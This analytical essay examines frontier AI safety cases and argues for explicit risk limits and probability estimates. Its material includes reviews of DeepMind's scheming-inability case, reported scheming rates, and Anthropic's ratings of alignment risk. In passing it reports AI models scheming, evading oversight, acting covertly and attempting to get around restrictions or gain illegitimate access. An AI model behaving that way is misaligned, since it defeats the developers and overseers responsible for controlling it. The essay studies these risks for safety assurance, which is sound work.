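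A developer that goes ahead without defining acceptable risk still accepts the remaining risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it feels entitled to. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers make a "risk owner" responsible for accepting the residual risk or paying to reduce it further. They give the example of OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, which reported cutting the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest the remainder may be risk that the developer accepts.

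### No catastrophes to count

HSE could count deaths on building sites, and the engineers who worked on Concorde could start from the accident rate of existing aircraft. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a short run of years without one is weak evidence. If frontier AI systems had operated for four years without a catastrophe, a statistician who assumed a constant rate could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about

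3 ÷ 4 years = 0.75 per year.

Showing from experience alone that the rate was below 1 in 10 million a year would take 30 million years without an event. The systems would also have to stay the same throughout, but companies replace theirs every few months.

The best reason for leaving out an estimate is that it would be unreliable. Goemans and colleagues thought something similar, that nobody could yet measure reliably against a numerical threshold. AISI reports that researchers strongly disagree about how likely severe risks are.

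Safety engineers also give some support to keeping the sketches qualitative. Feakins and colleagues, who criticize the AI sketches on many other points, say that both safety engineers and AI alignment researchers accept qualitative argument. Thinking through how a model might do harm, and how testers could check for it, can reduce risk before anyone quantifies it. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to be difficult to use on frontier AI. One of their examples is formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified, and which engineers have long found hard to apply even to simpler programs.

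Yet in the usual procedure that Feakins and colleagues describe, engineers also specify an acceptable level of risk. So safety engineers who accept a qualitative argument still expect a criterion. Setting one doesn't require a history of accidents. The NRC, for example, set its safety goals for nuclear reactors relative to everyday risks.

Feakins and colleagues raise another difficulty that a defender of qualitative sketches could use. If human extinction counts as an infinite harm, then multiplying probability by severity gives infinity for any system with even a tiny chance of causing it. Their answer is the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, under which an operator may stop reducing risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule avoids the infinity, but on its own it is a poor substitute for a limit, because the risk can still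 be enormous if the remaining safeguards are very expensive. HSE avoids this problem by combining the rule with upper limits on risk.

The lack of data also counts against the qualitative conclusion. If nobody can tell whether the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, nobody can tell whether it is "very low" either. A developer in that position could honestly report a wide range or say that it doesn't know. It would have grounds for calling the risk acceptable only if the top of that range were below the limit.

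### Attackers who adapt

Defenders of qualitative sketches could say that probabilities from other industries, such as the chance that a valve corrodes, are a bad model for AI because criminals deliberately look for the weakest point in a safety system. An estimate made in March may be wrong by June because people have found a new way to misuse the system.

Clymer and colleagues supply much of the material for this argument, although they don't draw that conclusion from it. They expect users to find new ways of making AI systems behave harmfully after release, and they warn that evaluators may put in less effort than all the users together. They also reject the simplest formula for the risk from many copies of a system. If each of *n* parts of a deployment has an independent probability *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome, the total is

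1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 parts and a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the formula gives about 9.5 per cent. Clymer and colleagues consider the formula inappropriate, partly because developers may notice a failed attempt and respond, which changes the odds of the next one. The parts are therefore not independent, and the result could be much too high. It could also be too low if something that defeats one copy of a model defeats all of them.

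This is a good objection to a single figure meant to hold for years, but a qualitative claim goes out of date just as quickly. If users find a better technique, "the system cannot help attackers" becomes false at the same time as the estimate. Clymer and colleagues therefore want each safety case to cover a fixed period, and want auditors to withdraw approval when new evidence undermines it. A developer could then revise its estimate as attackers change. The limit on acceptable risk wouldn't need to change, because the public's tolerance for a thousand deaths doesn't depend on the attackers' skill.

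### Numbers that mislead

A defender could also argue that numbers are easy to misread and misuse. "1 in 4 million" looks like a measurement, even if a few people guessed it in a meeting. Executives and journalists will repeat the figure and drop the caveats. Worse, a team with a release date to meet can adjust the inputs until the result passes.

The second worry is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a company estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 a year, by multiplying six uncertain quantities, and that the limit is 1 in a million. It is over the limit by a factor of 50. Now the analysts look again at their six inputs and decide that each was too pessimistic by a factor of two:

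20,000 × 2⁶ = 1,280,000

The estimate is now 1 in 1.28 million, so the system passes. Nobody had to lie, and each change would probably look reasonable on its own.

A company that wants to release a system could adjust the inputs to its risk estimate, which is a reason to distrust the estimate and to insist on seeing the inputs and the range. It is a bad reason to prefer words, because changing "low" to "very low" takes less effort than changing several inputs and leaves a reviewer with nothing to compare. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because they are so hard to write and review well, but that criticism applies to all safety cases, including those with no numbers. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision.

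Regulators have ways of handling misleading numbers. The FAA, for example, refuses to accept a calculation that experience contradicts. Decision-makers may also want a figure despite the risk that it misleads. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, think it would be valuable to express the degree of belief in a top-level claim as a probability, though the methods for doing so have problems of their own.

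The worry about adjustment supports fixing a risk limit in advance, because a company can then adjust only its estimate and not the limit as well.

### Tests that exist now

The most practical reason to keep sketches qualitative is that developers can already test capabilities. Two teams can run the same test on the same model and compare results, but no one can do this for the probability of a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already use such tests to make reasonable inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues give tests for dangerous capabilities their top rating for practicality, meaning they think a leading company could run them within a year without fundamental research.

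They also think such tests can provide strong evidence, provided the developer shows a large *margin of safety*. A model that fails even easy versions of a dangerous task is a long way from performing the real one, so setting a precise limit for it would be a waste of effort. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that struggled to write a coherent story, would have met any reasonable limit.

The same authors rate these tests as weak for more capable systems, because they expect an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous capabilities. In March 2024 they wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. According to Bowman's findings, that description no longer fitted Anthropic's models by late 2025. As the margin between actual and dangerous capabilities shrinks, it becomes harder to justify keeping a sketch qualitative, because the developer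 has to justify the pass mark by reference to a level of risk.

Feakins and colleagues compare the capability levels in AI companies' policies to *safety integrity levels*, grades that engineers assign to a machine's safety functions. Engineers start with a risk assessment, use it to choose the grade, and then work out how much the safety function has to reduce the risk. Published industry standards usually support the grades. Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so a developer who starts from the capability level has skipped the assessment needed to decide where that level should be.

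### When someone relies on the sketch

A sketch can't hurt anyone while it stays in a research paper, but AISI hopes that developers will use safety cases to make decisions. A developer in a hurry could take a published template, fill in its own test results and keep the wording of the conclusion. It could not then defend leaving acceptable risk undefined, or omitting probability estimates, by saying that a sketch only shows the shape of an argument. Whoever wrote the template may still have done nothing wrong, but the developer would have made a decision that affects real people and would have to say what it decided.

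In an example from Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, someone posts a new way around a model's safeguards on social media, and the company's incident team checks the safety case to see whether the existing protections are still good enough. Suppose the team finds that the annual probability of a serious attack has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If the safety case sets a limit of 2 in 100,000, the team knows it has to act. If it describes the risk only as "not unacceptable", the team has to set a limit during an emergency, when commercial interests could influence the choice.

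Customers have an even harder time understanding a safety case, because they were not there when the developer wrote it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's inability argument about scheming. Reviewers of that case had to assume a meaning for "severe harm", and chose more than $1 billion of damage. Many customers would find that threshold far too high. A hospital that bought the model could lose $50 million and several patients without the developer's claim being false. The paper recommends that developers tell customers the conditions under which a safety claim holds and the duties it places on them, as makers of railway signals and car parts do. For the hospital, those conditions would need to include how much harm the developer counted as severe.

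## The case for defining acceptable risk before arguing that it is met

Engineers who build and check safety cases in other industries object on practical grounds to leaving acceptable risk undefined. A lower limit on risk requires stronger evidence, so if nobody has set a limit, a reviewer can read every test result in a safety case and still not know whether the results are good enough.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for defining acceptable risk before claiming that it is met. The preprint examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for one of its models.

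### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Phuong and colleagues published DeepMind's case in 2025. According to the reviewers' summary, they conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. They argue that to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. They support this with published research and DeepMind's own analysis of threats. They then use Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on proxy tasks to argue that it lacks at least one of these abilities.

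The reviewers could not tell whether this case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. DeepMind cites it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company's safety framework requires an acceptable assessment of dangerous capabilities before an external release. But the framework also describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers chose to apply the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case only as research, some of the gaps the reviewers found are as excusable as those in a sketch. Even then, DeepMind should have said so, because anyone who reads the model card could think the case was one of the reasons the company released the model.

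Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and challenging safety cases through claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters. It aims for enough confidence that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so the team was not neutral about the method. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural wish to confirm that it was safe.

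The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The review includes no response from DeepMind to the findings. The reviewers praise the company for publishing the case and for being "unusually explicit" about the argument's structure, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

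### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind's paper gives examples of severe harm, such as cyberattacks, but no threshold for severity. The reviewers consider external review impossible unless the developer fully defines the property it claims, so they had to supply a definition themselves. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion of losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. In an appendix they instead write "more than 100 deaths", which makes more sense because an incident that kills more than 1,000 people should also count as severe. They based the figures on a New York statute and a British security agency's scale.

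The reviewers also quote a separate DeepMind paper on the safety of advanced AI, which describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leaves the threshold open. DeepMind would count an event that permanently destroyed humanity, but not a fatal crash of a self-driving car, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. It regards everything in between as "the purview of society".

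The reviewers answer that, until society reaches a consensus, DeepMind has to make clear what scale of harm its safety case covers. They are right, because DeepMind can describe what its argument covers without deciding what the public should tolerate, just as an engineer can certify a bridge for 40-tonne lorries without deciding which lorries the council lets across.

DeepMind's rule that regular harms are not severe could also exclude large increases in those harms. Criminals regularly attack hospitals with ransomware, so an AI system that tripled the number of attacks might not count as causing severe harm, even if the extra damage ran into billions of dollars. The reviewers' definition has a similar problem because it counts only single incidents. It would exclude a thousand separate attacks that each killed one patient.

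The choice of threshold affects one of the reviewers' arguments. DeepMind assumes that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offer two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss was below their $1 billion threshold. With a threshold of $100 million, both accidents would count against DeepMind's assumption.

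A severity threshold is also not enough for a risk acceptance criterion, which needs a limit on probability too. The reviewers define how bad a harm has to be but not how improbable it should be.

### How the limit sets the standard of evidence

The reviewers explain that engineers in established industries define the system, identify what can go wrong, and set targets for how safe it must be. The engineers then provide evidence that the system meets the targets and quantify the remaining risk. They set the targets early because the targets determine what evidence to collect.

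Suppose the water company runs 3,000 realistic drills, and the alarm catches the wrong dose every time. If the drills are independent, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the alarm misses fewer than 1 wrong dose in 1,000. If that is the highest miss rate it will accept, the engineers can stop testing. If the limit is 1 in a million, they need about 3 million drills without a miss, which would take nearly six years at one a minute. They would do better to install a second alarm of a different design and show that the two do not fail together. A company that chose its limit after testing might therefore find that it had collected the wrong kind of evidence.

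The reviewers found no target for acceptable risk in DeepMind's case. They also found no *criticality analysis*, an assessment of how dangerous a failure would be and therefore how rigorous the safety work has to be. They conclude that without either, nobody can determine how good the evidence needs to be.

The reviewers did their own criticality analysis, which considered how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and how well anyone could control it. Severity was high, since the case is about severe harm. Reach depended on whether DeepMind used "internal deployment" to mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Control was uncertain, so the reviewers rated the case as highly critical overall. In the car or aviation industry, they write, a comparable rating would require a formal hazard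 analysis, quantitative risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence and an independent assessment.

DeepMind relies almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers doubt that such tests could ever be enough, because engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. But the reviewers give no unit for that figure, which in aviation applies per flight hour to each catastrophic failure condition. For a system that ran all year, 10⁻⁹ per hour would be about 1 in 114,000 per year, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per year would be nearly 9,000 times stricter.

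The reviewers' conclusion would probably hold even under a much looser limit. The Health and Safety Executive's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, and showing from experience alone that a system met it would take 15,000 years of trouble-free operation. But the reviewers are asking DeepMind for a well-defined target, so they should have said what their own figure measured.

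The reviewers found serious faults in DeepMind's case without using a numerical limit. A reviewer can often reject a weak argument this way, because a step that does not follow is a fault whatever the limit. But to accept the case, a reviewer would have to say what standard it had met. That standard could be a grade of the kind carmakers use, provided that someone had worked out beforehand which grade the danger required.

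### "Could not" and "almost certainly"

DeepMind describes the model in its paper's abstract as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but the top-level claim in the argument diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The diagram omits "almost certainly". It also omits the restriction to scheming that DeepMind repeats throughout the text, so the claim appears to cover every kind of severe harm. The reviewers understand this breadth to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

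The qualifier matters because it admits that DeepMind could be wrong, which leads a reviewer to ask how probable that is. DeepMind expects its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. Suppose that a model which had the dangerous abilities after all would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm in that time. If DeepMind is 99 per cent sure that the model lacks them, the probability of harm is

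0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000.

If it is 90 per cent sure, the probability is 1 in 10,000. With a limit of 1 in 50,000, the model would pass at 99 per cent and fail at 90 per cent. Some people would say "almost certainly" in both cases, so the phrase doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the model is within the limit. "Could not" is worse, because it implies that there is no risk to compare with the limit.

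### Doubts that nobody has resolved

The reviewers checked the logic of the argument and listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind acknowledged, for example, that it had compared the model with very few people, that their results were noisy, and that its tests might be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do elsewhere. DeepMind considers the defeaters it raised important but expects its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers infer that the company has accepted the remaining risk, but they found no estimate of that risk and no explanation of why it is acceptable.

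The reviewers are not quite consistent about how to handle such doubts. They write that a completed safety case should have no defeaters, but they also allow unresolved defeaters if the developer quantifies the risk and justifies accepting it. Allowing them is more sensible, since some doubt remains about every real system.

To justify accepting a doubt, however, the developer needs a risk limit. Assurance 2.0 requires that no credible doubt could change the conclusion, and whether a doubt could do so depends on how close the risk is to the limit. For example, a doubt might, if correct, raise the risk from 1 in 10 million a year to 1 in a million. The conclusion would still hold if the limit were 1 in 100,000, but not if it were 1 in 5 million. Without a limit, the developer can dismiss the doubt as minor, a critic can call it fatal, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

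One defeater the reviewers added is that DeepMind set a pass mark arbitrarily in its tests of situational awareness. According to the reviewers, DeepMind itself described thresholds in its paper as "somewhat arbitrary", and it deserves credit for saying so. But without a limit on risk, it had nothing from which to derive a pass mark, so some arbitrariness was unavoidable.

### Why the reviewers reported no likelihood ratios

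The reviewers want developers to set a quantified target for each hazard, such as the maximum tolerable probability of harm in a deployment period. This target would be part of a definition of acceptable risk. The reviewers also want a quantitative summary, which would need estimates, showing that the residual risk from each hazard is below its target. They make a better case for the target than for the estimates, partly because they had trouble with numbers themselves.

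Two members of the team examined how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. They asked whether the results would be more expected if a claim were true than if it were false. The usual way to put a number on this is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(results, if the claim is true) ÷ P(results, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the results are equally probable whether the claim is true or false, and a ratio of 10 means that they are ten times as probable if it is true. In the main text, the reviewers used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of ratios. They explain that the probabilities would be highly subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlap. More exact arithmetic would also not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry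 over to real use.

The overlap alone could produce a wildly wrong number. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine of them tested essentially the same ability, which left about three distinct tests. Suppose that each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who treated all 11 as independent would multiply the ratios to get

2¹¹ = 2,048,

whereas three independent tests would give only 2³ = 8.

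The reviewers found moderate confirmation that the model lacked the abilities in the forms the tests measured, but only weak confirmation that it lacked them in the forms that would matter in deployment, which is what the safety case must show. The two who did this work found it valuable as a discipline, but the outputs were "not directly useful".

DeepMind could decline to quantify its residual risk for the same reasons. The probabilities would be subjective, the evidence would overlap, and the real disagreement would be about what the tests mean. The reviewers' request for an estimate therefore needs a stronger defence than they give it. The same objection doesn't apply to their request for a limit. A limit is a decision about what to allow, not a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim, as a likelihood ratio is, so people can set one however poor the evidence is.

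### The missing risk assessment

Feakins and colleagues make the related complaint that the AI sketches skip the risk assessment on which a safety case rests. They list 13 documents as examples of this literature, including the cyber template and the scheming sketch but not DeepMind's scheming case, so they found the problem largely in other work.

Engineers usually assess the risks and set an acceptable level before they use a safety case to present and justify what they did. The AI sketches tend to start with a finished model and base the argument for its safety on the developer finding nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where systems are safe to deploy because engineers reduced the chance of harm through decisions made throughout development, not because "when planes are tested they do not crash".

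A developer that skips the risk assessment skips the stage at which someone would normally set the limit on acceptable risk. If the waterworks engineers began with a risk assessment, they would have to list "customers poisoned" as a hazard, with a severity and a tolerable probability, before they chose an alarm. Starting from a finished system and a folder of test logs, they could write "acceptably safe" at the top of the safety case without filling in those entries or discussing what the phrase meant.

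Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. They argue that the record of those industries doesn't support safety cases that drop the methods the industries relied on. This is a good argument against a developer who cites the nuclear industry's record and then presents a real safety case with no limit on risk. It is less convincing against a research sketch, which is only meant to show the structure of an argument.

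Feakins and colleagues write that the people affected, such as regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much residual risk they are willing to tolerate. In the preprint of their paper, they also ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths. They ask who decides this and do not answer. They and DeepMind therefore agree that a company should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. But in the procedure Feakins and colleagues describe, somebody has to decide this before the developer can finish the safety case, whereas DeepMind published its case with the question still open.

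Their own example of a safety case has the same gap. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They illustrate such impact with "large-scale and irreversible physical damage" but do not quantify it. A lower-level claim is that the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, is "sufficiently controlled". They do not define "sufficiently", and several of the results they list as evidence have the placeholder X per cent instead of a figure. The example is only an illustration, so it deserves the same allowances as the AI sketches. But a developer who copied it would still have to decide how low the risk must be before the controls are sufficient.

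## The case for stating a probability of harm

Even after someone sets a limit on acceptable risk, a reviewer needs to know how large the risk is. Some critics therefore want developers to publish an estimate of the probability of harm as well as a definition of acceptable risk. Early estimates would be rough, but other people could still check them.

### Limits on probability and severity

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of what a risk limit for AI could look like. In one, an AI system must not increase by more than Y percentage points the probability that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage.

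Anyone filling in X and Y first has to decide what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but they point out that a terrorist might need several years to develop a biological weapon. A limit on harm within a year would miss that attack. Where a danger already exists without AI, they usually prefer to measure the increase in absolute terms. In a country where heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year and sharks kill two, a 5 per cent rise means 5,000 extra deaths a year from heart attacks but only one extra death from sharks every ten years.

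The right limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. For rocket launches, American regulators used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the old total:

3 × 30 in a million = 90 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to prefer limits on risk to capability thresholds. The main reason is that limits on risk concern harm to people, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. Limits on risk also let a company measure different dangers in the same units. A company that sets one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology could be accepting a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without knowing it. If it estimated expected deaths per year for both, it could see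 the imbalance and move safety staff to the more dangerous area.

The authors concede that a company could get this last benefit from estimates without setting a limit. But without a limit fixed in advance, a company can more easily ignore an estimate or decide after seeing it that the risk is acceptable.

Estimates can also help developers. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict. A model might be able to help with a terrible attack that hardly anyone is in a position to carry out.

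### Working back to a test score

Despite these advantages, Koessler and colleagues do not want risk estimates to determine whether a company releases a model. They consider the estimates too unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from and people don't understand well why AI systems fail. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

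Take the earlier example of 100 non-experts a year who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a poisoning at a waterworks, or about 1 in 1,000 between them. Suppose that the limit allows an AI system to add 0.2 percentage points, which brings the total to 3 in 1,000. If all 100 attackers use the system, each can have a chance of success of at most

0.003 ÷ 100 = 3 in 100,000.

The developer then works out what level of hacking ability in a model would triple a non-expert's chances, and sets the capability threshold there. If safeguards deny help to 90 of the 100 attackers, the other ten could each have a chance of 21 in 100,000 before the total reached the limit, so the developer could release a more capable model.

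Other people can correct the figure of 100 attackers, even though it may be little better than a guess. If police records showed 1,000 attempts a year, anyone could see that the threshold was too high. The same records couldn't be used to challenge the pass mark in the cyber template, which leaves out the number of attackers.

Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should "inform" decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a worrying estimate if it had good reasons to think the estimate was unreliable or if the capability brought large benefits.

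This advice is sensible for a company that wants to know the risk, but it leaves a large loophole. A company under pressure to release a model may notice that an estimate is unreliable only when the estimate is inconvenient. Publishing the estimate and the reasons for overriding it would make the loophole harder to abuse.

Koessler and colleagues foresee that companies will be tempted to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies divide the chain of events into steps and have a different assessor estimate each one. Using separate assessors would make it harder for analysts to bring a risk below the limit by halving six inputs. If six people each estimated one input without seeing the other estimates, none of them could tell how far to move their own number to get the desired result.

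### Estimates that others can attack

A more hostile group of critics wants the estimates made public mainly so that people can find fault with them. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the paper for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they do not claim to speak for all of MIRI.

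Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's understanding. Developers who keep building more powerful systems presumably disagree. Collman and colleagues invite those who believe the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them".

A developer might object that people would call any number it published wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that this is partly the point. Suppose a developer puts the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 50. If both show their working, they might find that they agree about the model's abilities and that almost all of their disagreement is about how often the safeguards fail. They could then test the safeguards. If the developer had only called the risk "acceptable", the critic would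 not know which part of the reasoning to dispute.

The paper asks each company for its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the residual risk it is willing to accept. It also asks how often the company's tests raise false alarms and how often they miss a danger, with an explanation of every figure. It would allow companies to give these numbers in closed sessions, provided that the auditors or regulators present had the skill to spot inadequacies and the power to halt dangerous work. Closed sessions answer the worry that a published estimate might reveal secrets.

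Their best example concerns dangers that nobody understands well. Anthropic had left the risk from highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that ability sufficiently. Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported claim that the risk is below X per cent would justify leaving it out, whereas a lack of understanding does not. They are right, because leaving a risk out of the total has the same effect as setting it to zero. Suppose that a company has three well-understood risks of 1 in 10,000 each, and a fourth that could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. At the top of that range, the total is

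0.0003 + 0.01 = 0.0103, or about 1 in 97,

and nearly all of it comes from the risk that the company understands least.

Other parts of their argument are weaker. They suspect that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm politicians. The incentive is real, but they admit they can only guess how much of the missing estimates it explains and how much is due to honest mistakes or habit. They also give no number themselves, calling the likelihood of extinction-grade disasters "very high", which could mean 60 per cent or 99 per cent. The companies still have the greater duty to give a number, because they are building the systems.

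Some of the reviewed policies are also out of date. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models and assess the overall risk. This partly answers the complaint that companies list individual dangers without assessing their combined risk.

### How people read probability words

Research on climate reports suggests that readers can interpret a phrase like "very low" quite differently from what the writer intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives each of its probability terms a fixed numerical range. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability of at most 10 per cent. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what probabilities they thought sentences with these terms conveyed. People's answers were generally closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. They came closer to the official meanings when the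 sentences included the numerical range alongside the term.

These results apply only partly to safety cases. The participants were members of the public, whereas a safety case usually goes to specialists. The panel's words also cover probabilities that are very high by the standards of safety engineering. A 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe would count as "very unlikely" on the panel's scale, but no regulator would license a reactor with that risk. The experiment still shows that publishing a definition somewhere is not enough to make readers use it, and that printing the range next to the word helps.

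Specialists can also mean different things by the same word. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British safety authorities accept an annual probability of 1 in a million for an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office accepts 1 in 100 billion for an accident that kills as many people at fixed installations or in tunnels. There may be good reasons for this 100,000-fold difference, such as different costs of making each activity safer. People can ask for those reasons because both countries state numbers, whereas the difference would be hidden if both had written only "acceptable".

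Giving numbers also lets other people show when a developer is wrong. Nobody can test a claimed 1 in 10 million annual chance of catastrophe by waiting, but a company could forecast smaller failures that might come before one, such as a model damaging a customer's files or a safeguard going down for an hour. If it gave 200 such events a 1 per cent chance each, about two should happen. If 12 did, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its other estimates. If the company had instead called each event "unlikely", it could defend its forecasts by saying that unlikely events sometimes happen.

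### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each new model, describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. One risk it covers is alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rated this risk as "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

The following month, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating with a similar qualification, describing the risk in its *System Card* (2026) as "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". "Very low" therefore covers at least two levels of risk. A reader can't tell whether the newer models are 10 per cent riskier than the older ones or 50 times riskier, and only the first would be reassuring.

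The card gives many precise numbers about other things. Anthropic gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1 on an index of capability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 158.0 to 167.3. It also reports that its monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. This rate is useful for understanding the model's behaviour, but it is not a probability of harm. In 100 million responses, a rate just under 0.01 per cent would mean almost 10,000 attempts, and whether they mattered would depend on what the model was trying to do.

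The card's discussion of catastrophic risk gives no probability of harm, no limit to compare it with, and no definition of "very low". Anthropic argues mainly by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 is not more capable overall and does not appear to have more worrying tendencies, so Anthropic does not consider the risk higher than in its previous assessments. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a long analysis for every model, but the conclusion can be no more precise than the original assessment, and readers have to search earlier documents for the evidence behind it.

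### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raises the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low". It refers readers to the company's August 2026 Risk Report and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low". Because Anthropic had already raised its rating before it published the Opus 5.5 card, the different ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do not mean that it found the newer model more dangerous.

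Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating and explaining why. Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason, since even a small loss of confidence in an analysis can make the overall risk several times higher. But the change from "very low" to "low" shows only that the risk rose, not how much the incidents mattered.

The two ratings may not refer to the same harm. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable. In September, it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm", which is presumably worse and therefore less probable. If Anthropic meant the two phrases to differ, the risk rose by more than the change in rating suggests, because the higher rating now applies to a rarer kind of harm. If it meant the same harm both times, it should have used the same phrase.

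In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also calls the risk from automated AI research "low". In July, it described the catastrophic risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible". A reader can't add these ratings together. The total for the three risks would be about 1 in 33,000 a year if each "low" meant 1 in 100,000, but about 1 in 34 if each meant 1 in 100.

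### Combining "unlikely" with "somewhat likely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states the probabilities of the claims in its argument in words. According to the headings of its section on misalignment, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning a strong ability to act harmfully without people noticing. "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely", and if it exists, the catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These words are much better than a bare "cannot" because they express doubt and show which claims Anthropic thinks are weaker.

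The difficulty comes when a reader tries to combine them. As a rough illustration, suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: a severely misaligned model that nobody has detected, a strong ability to act covertly, and a failure to mitigate the harm. One reader takes "very unlikely" as 5 per cent, "unlikely" as 20 per cent and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as a 60 per cent chance of mitigation. For that reader the probability of all three is

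0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 1 in 250.

Another reader takes "very unlikely" as 0.1 per cent, "unlikely" as 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" as 80 per cent, and gets

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

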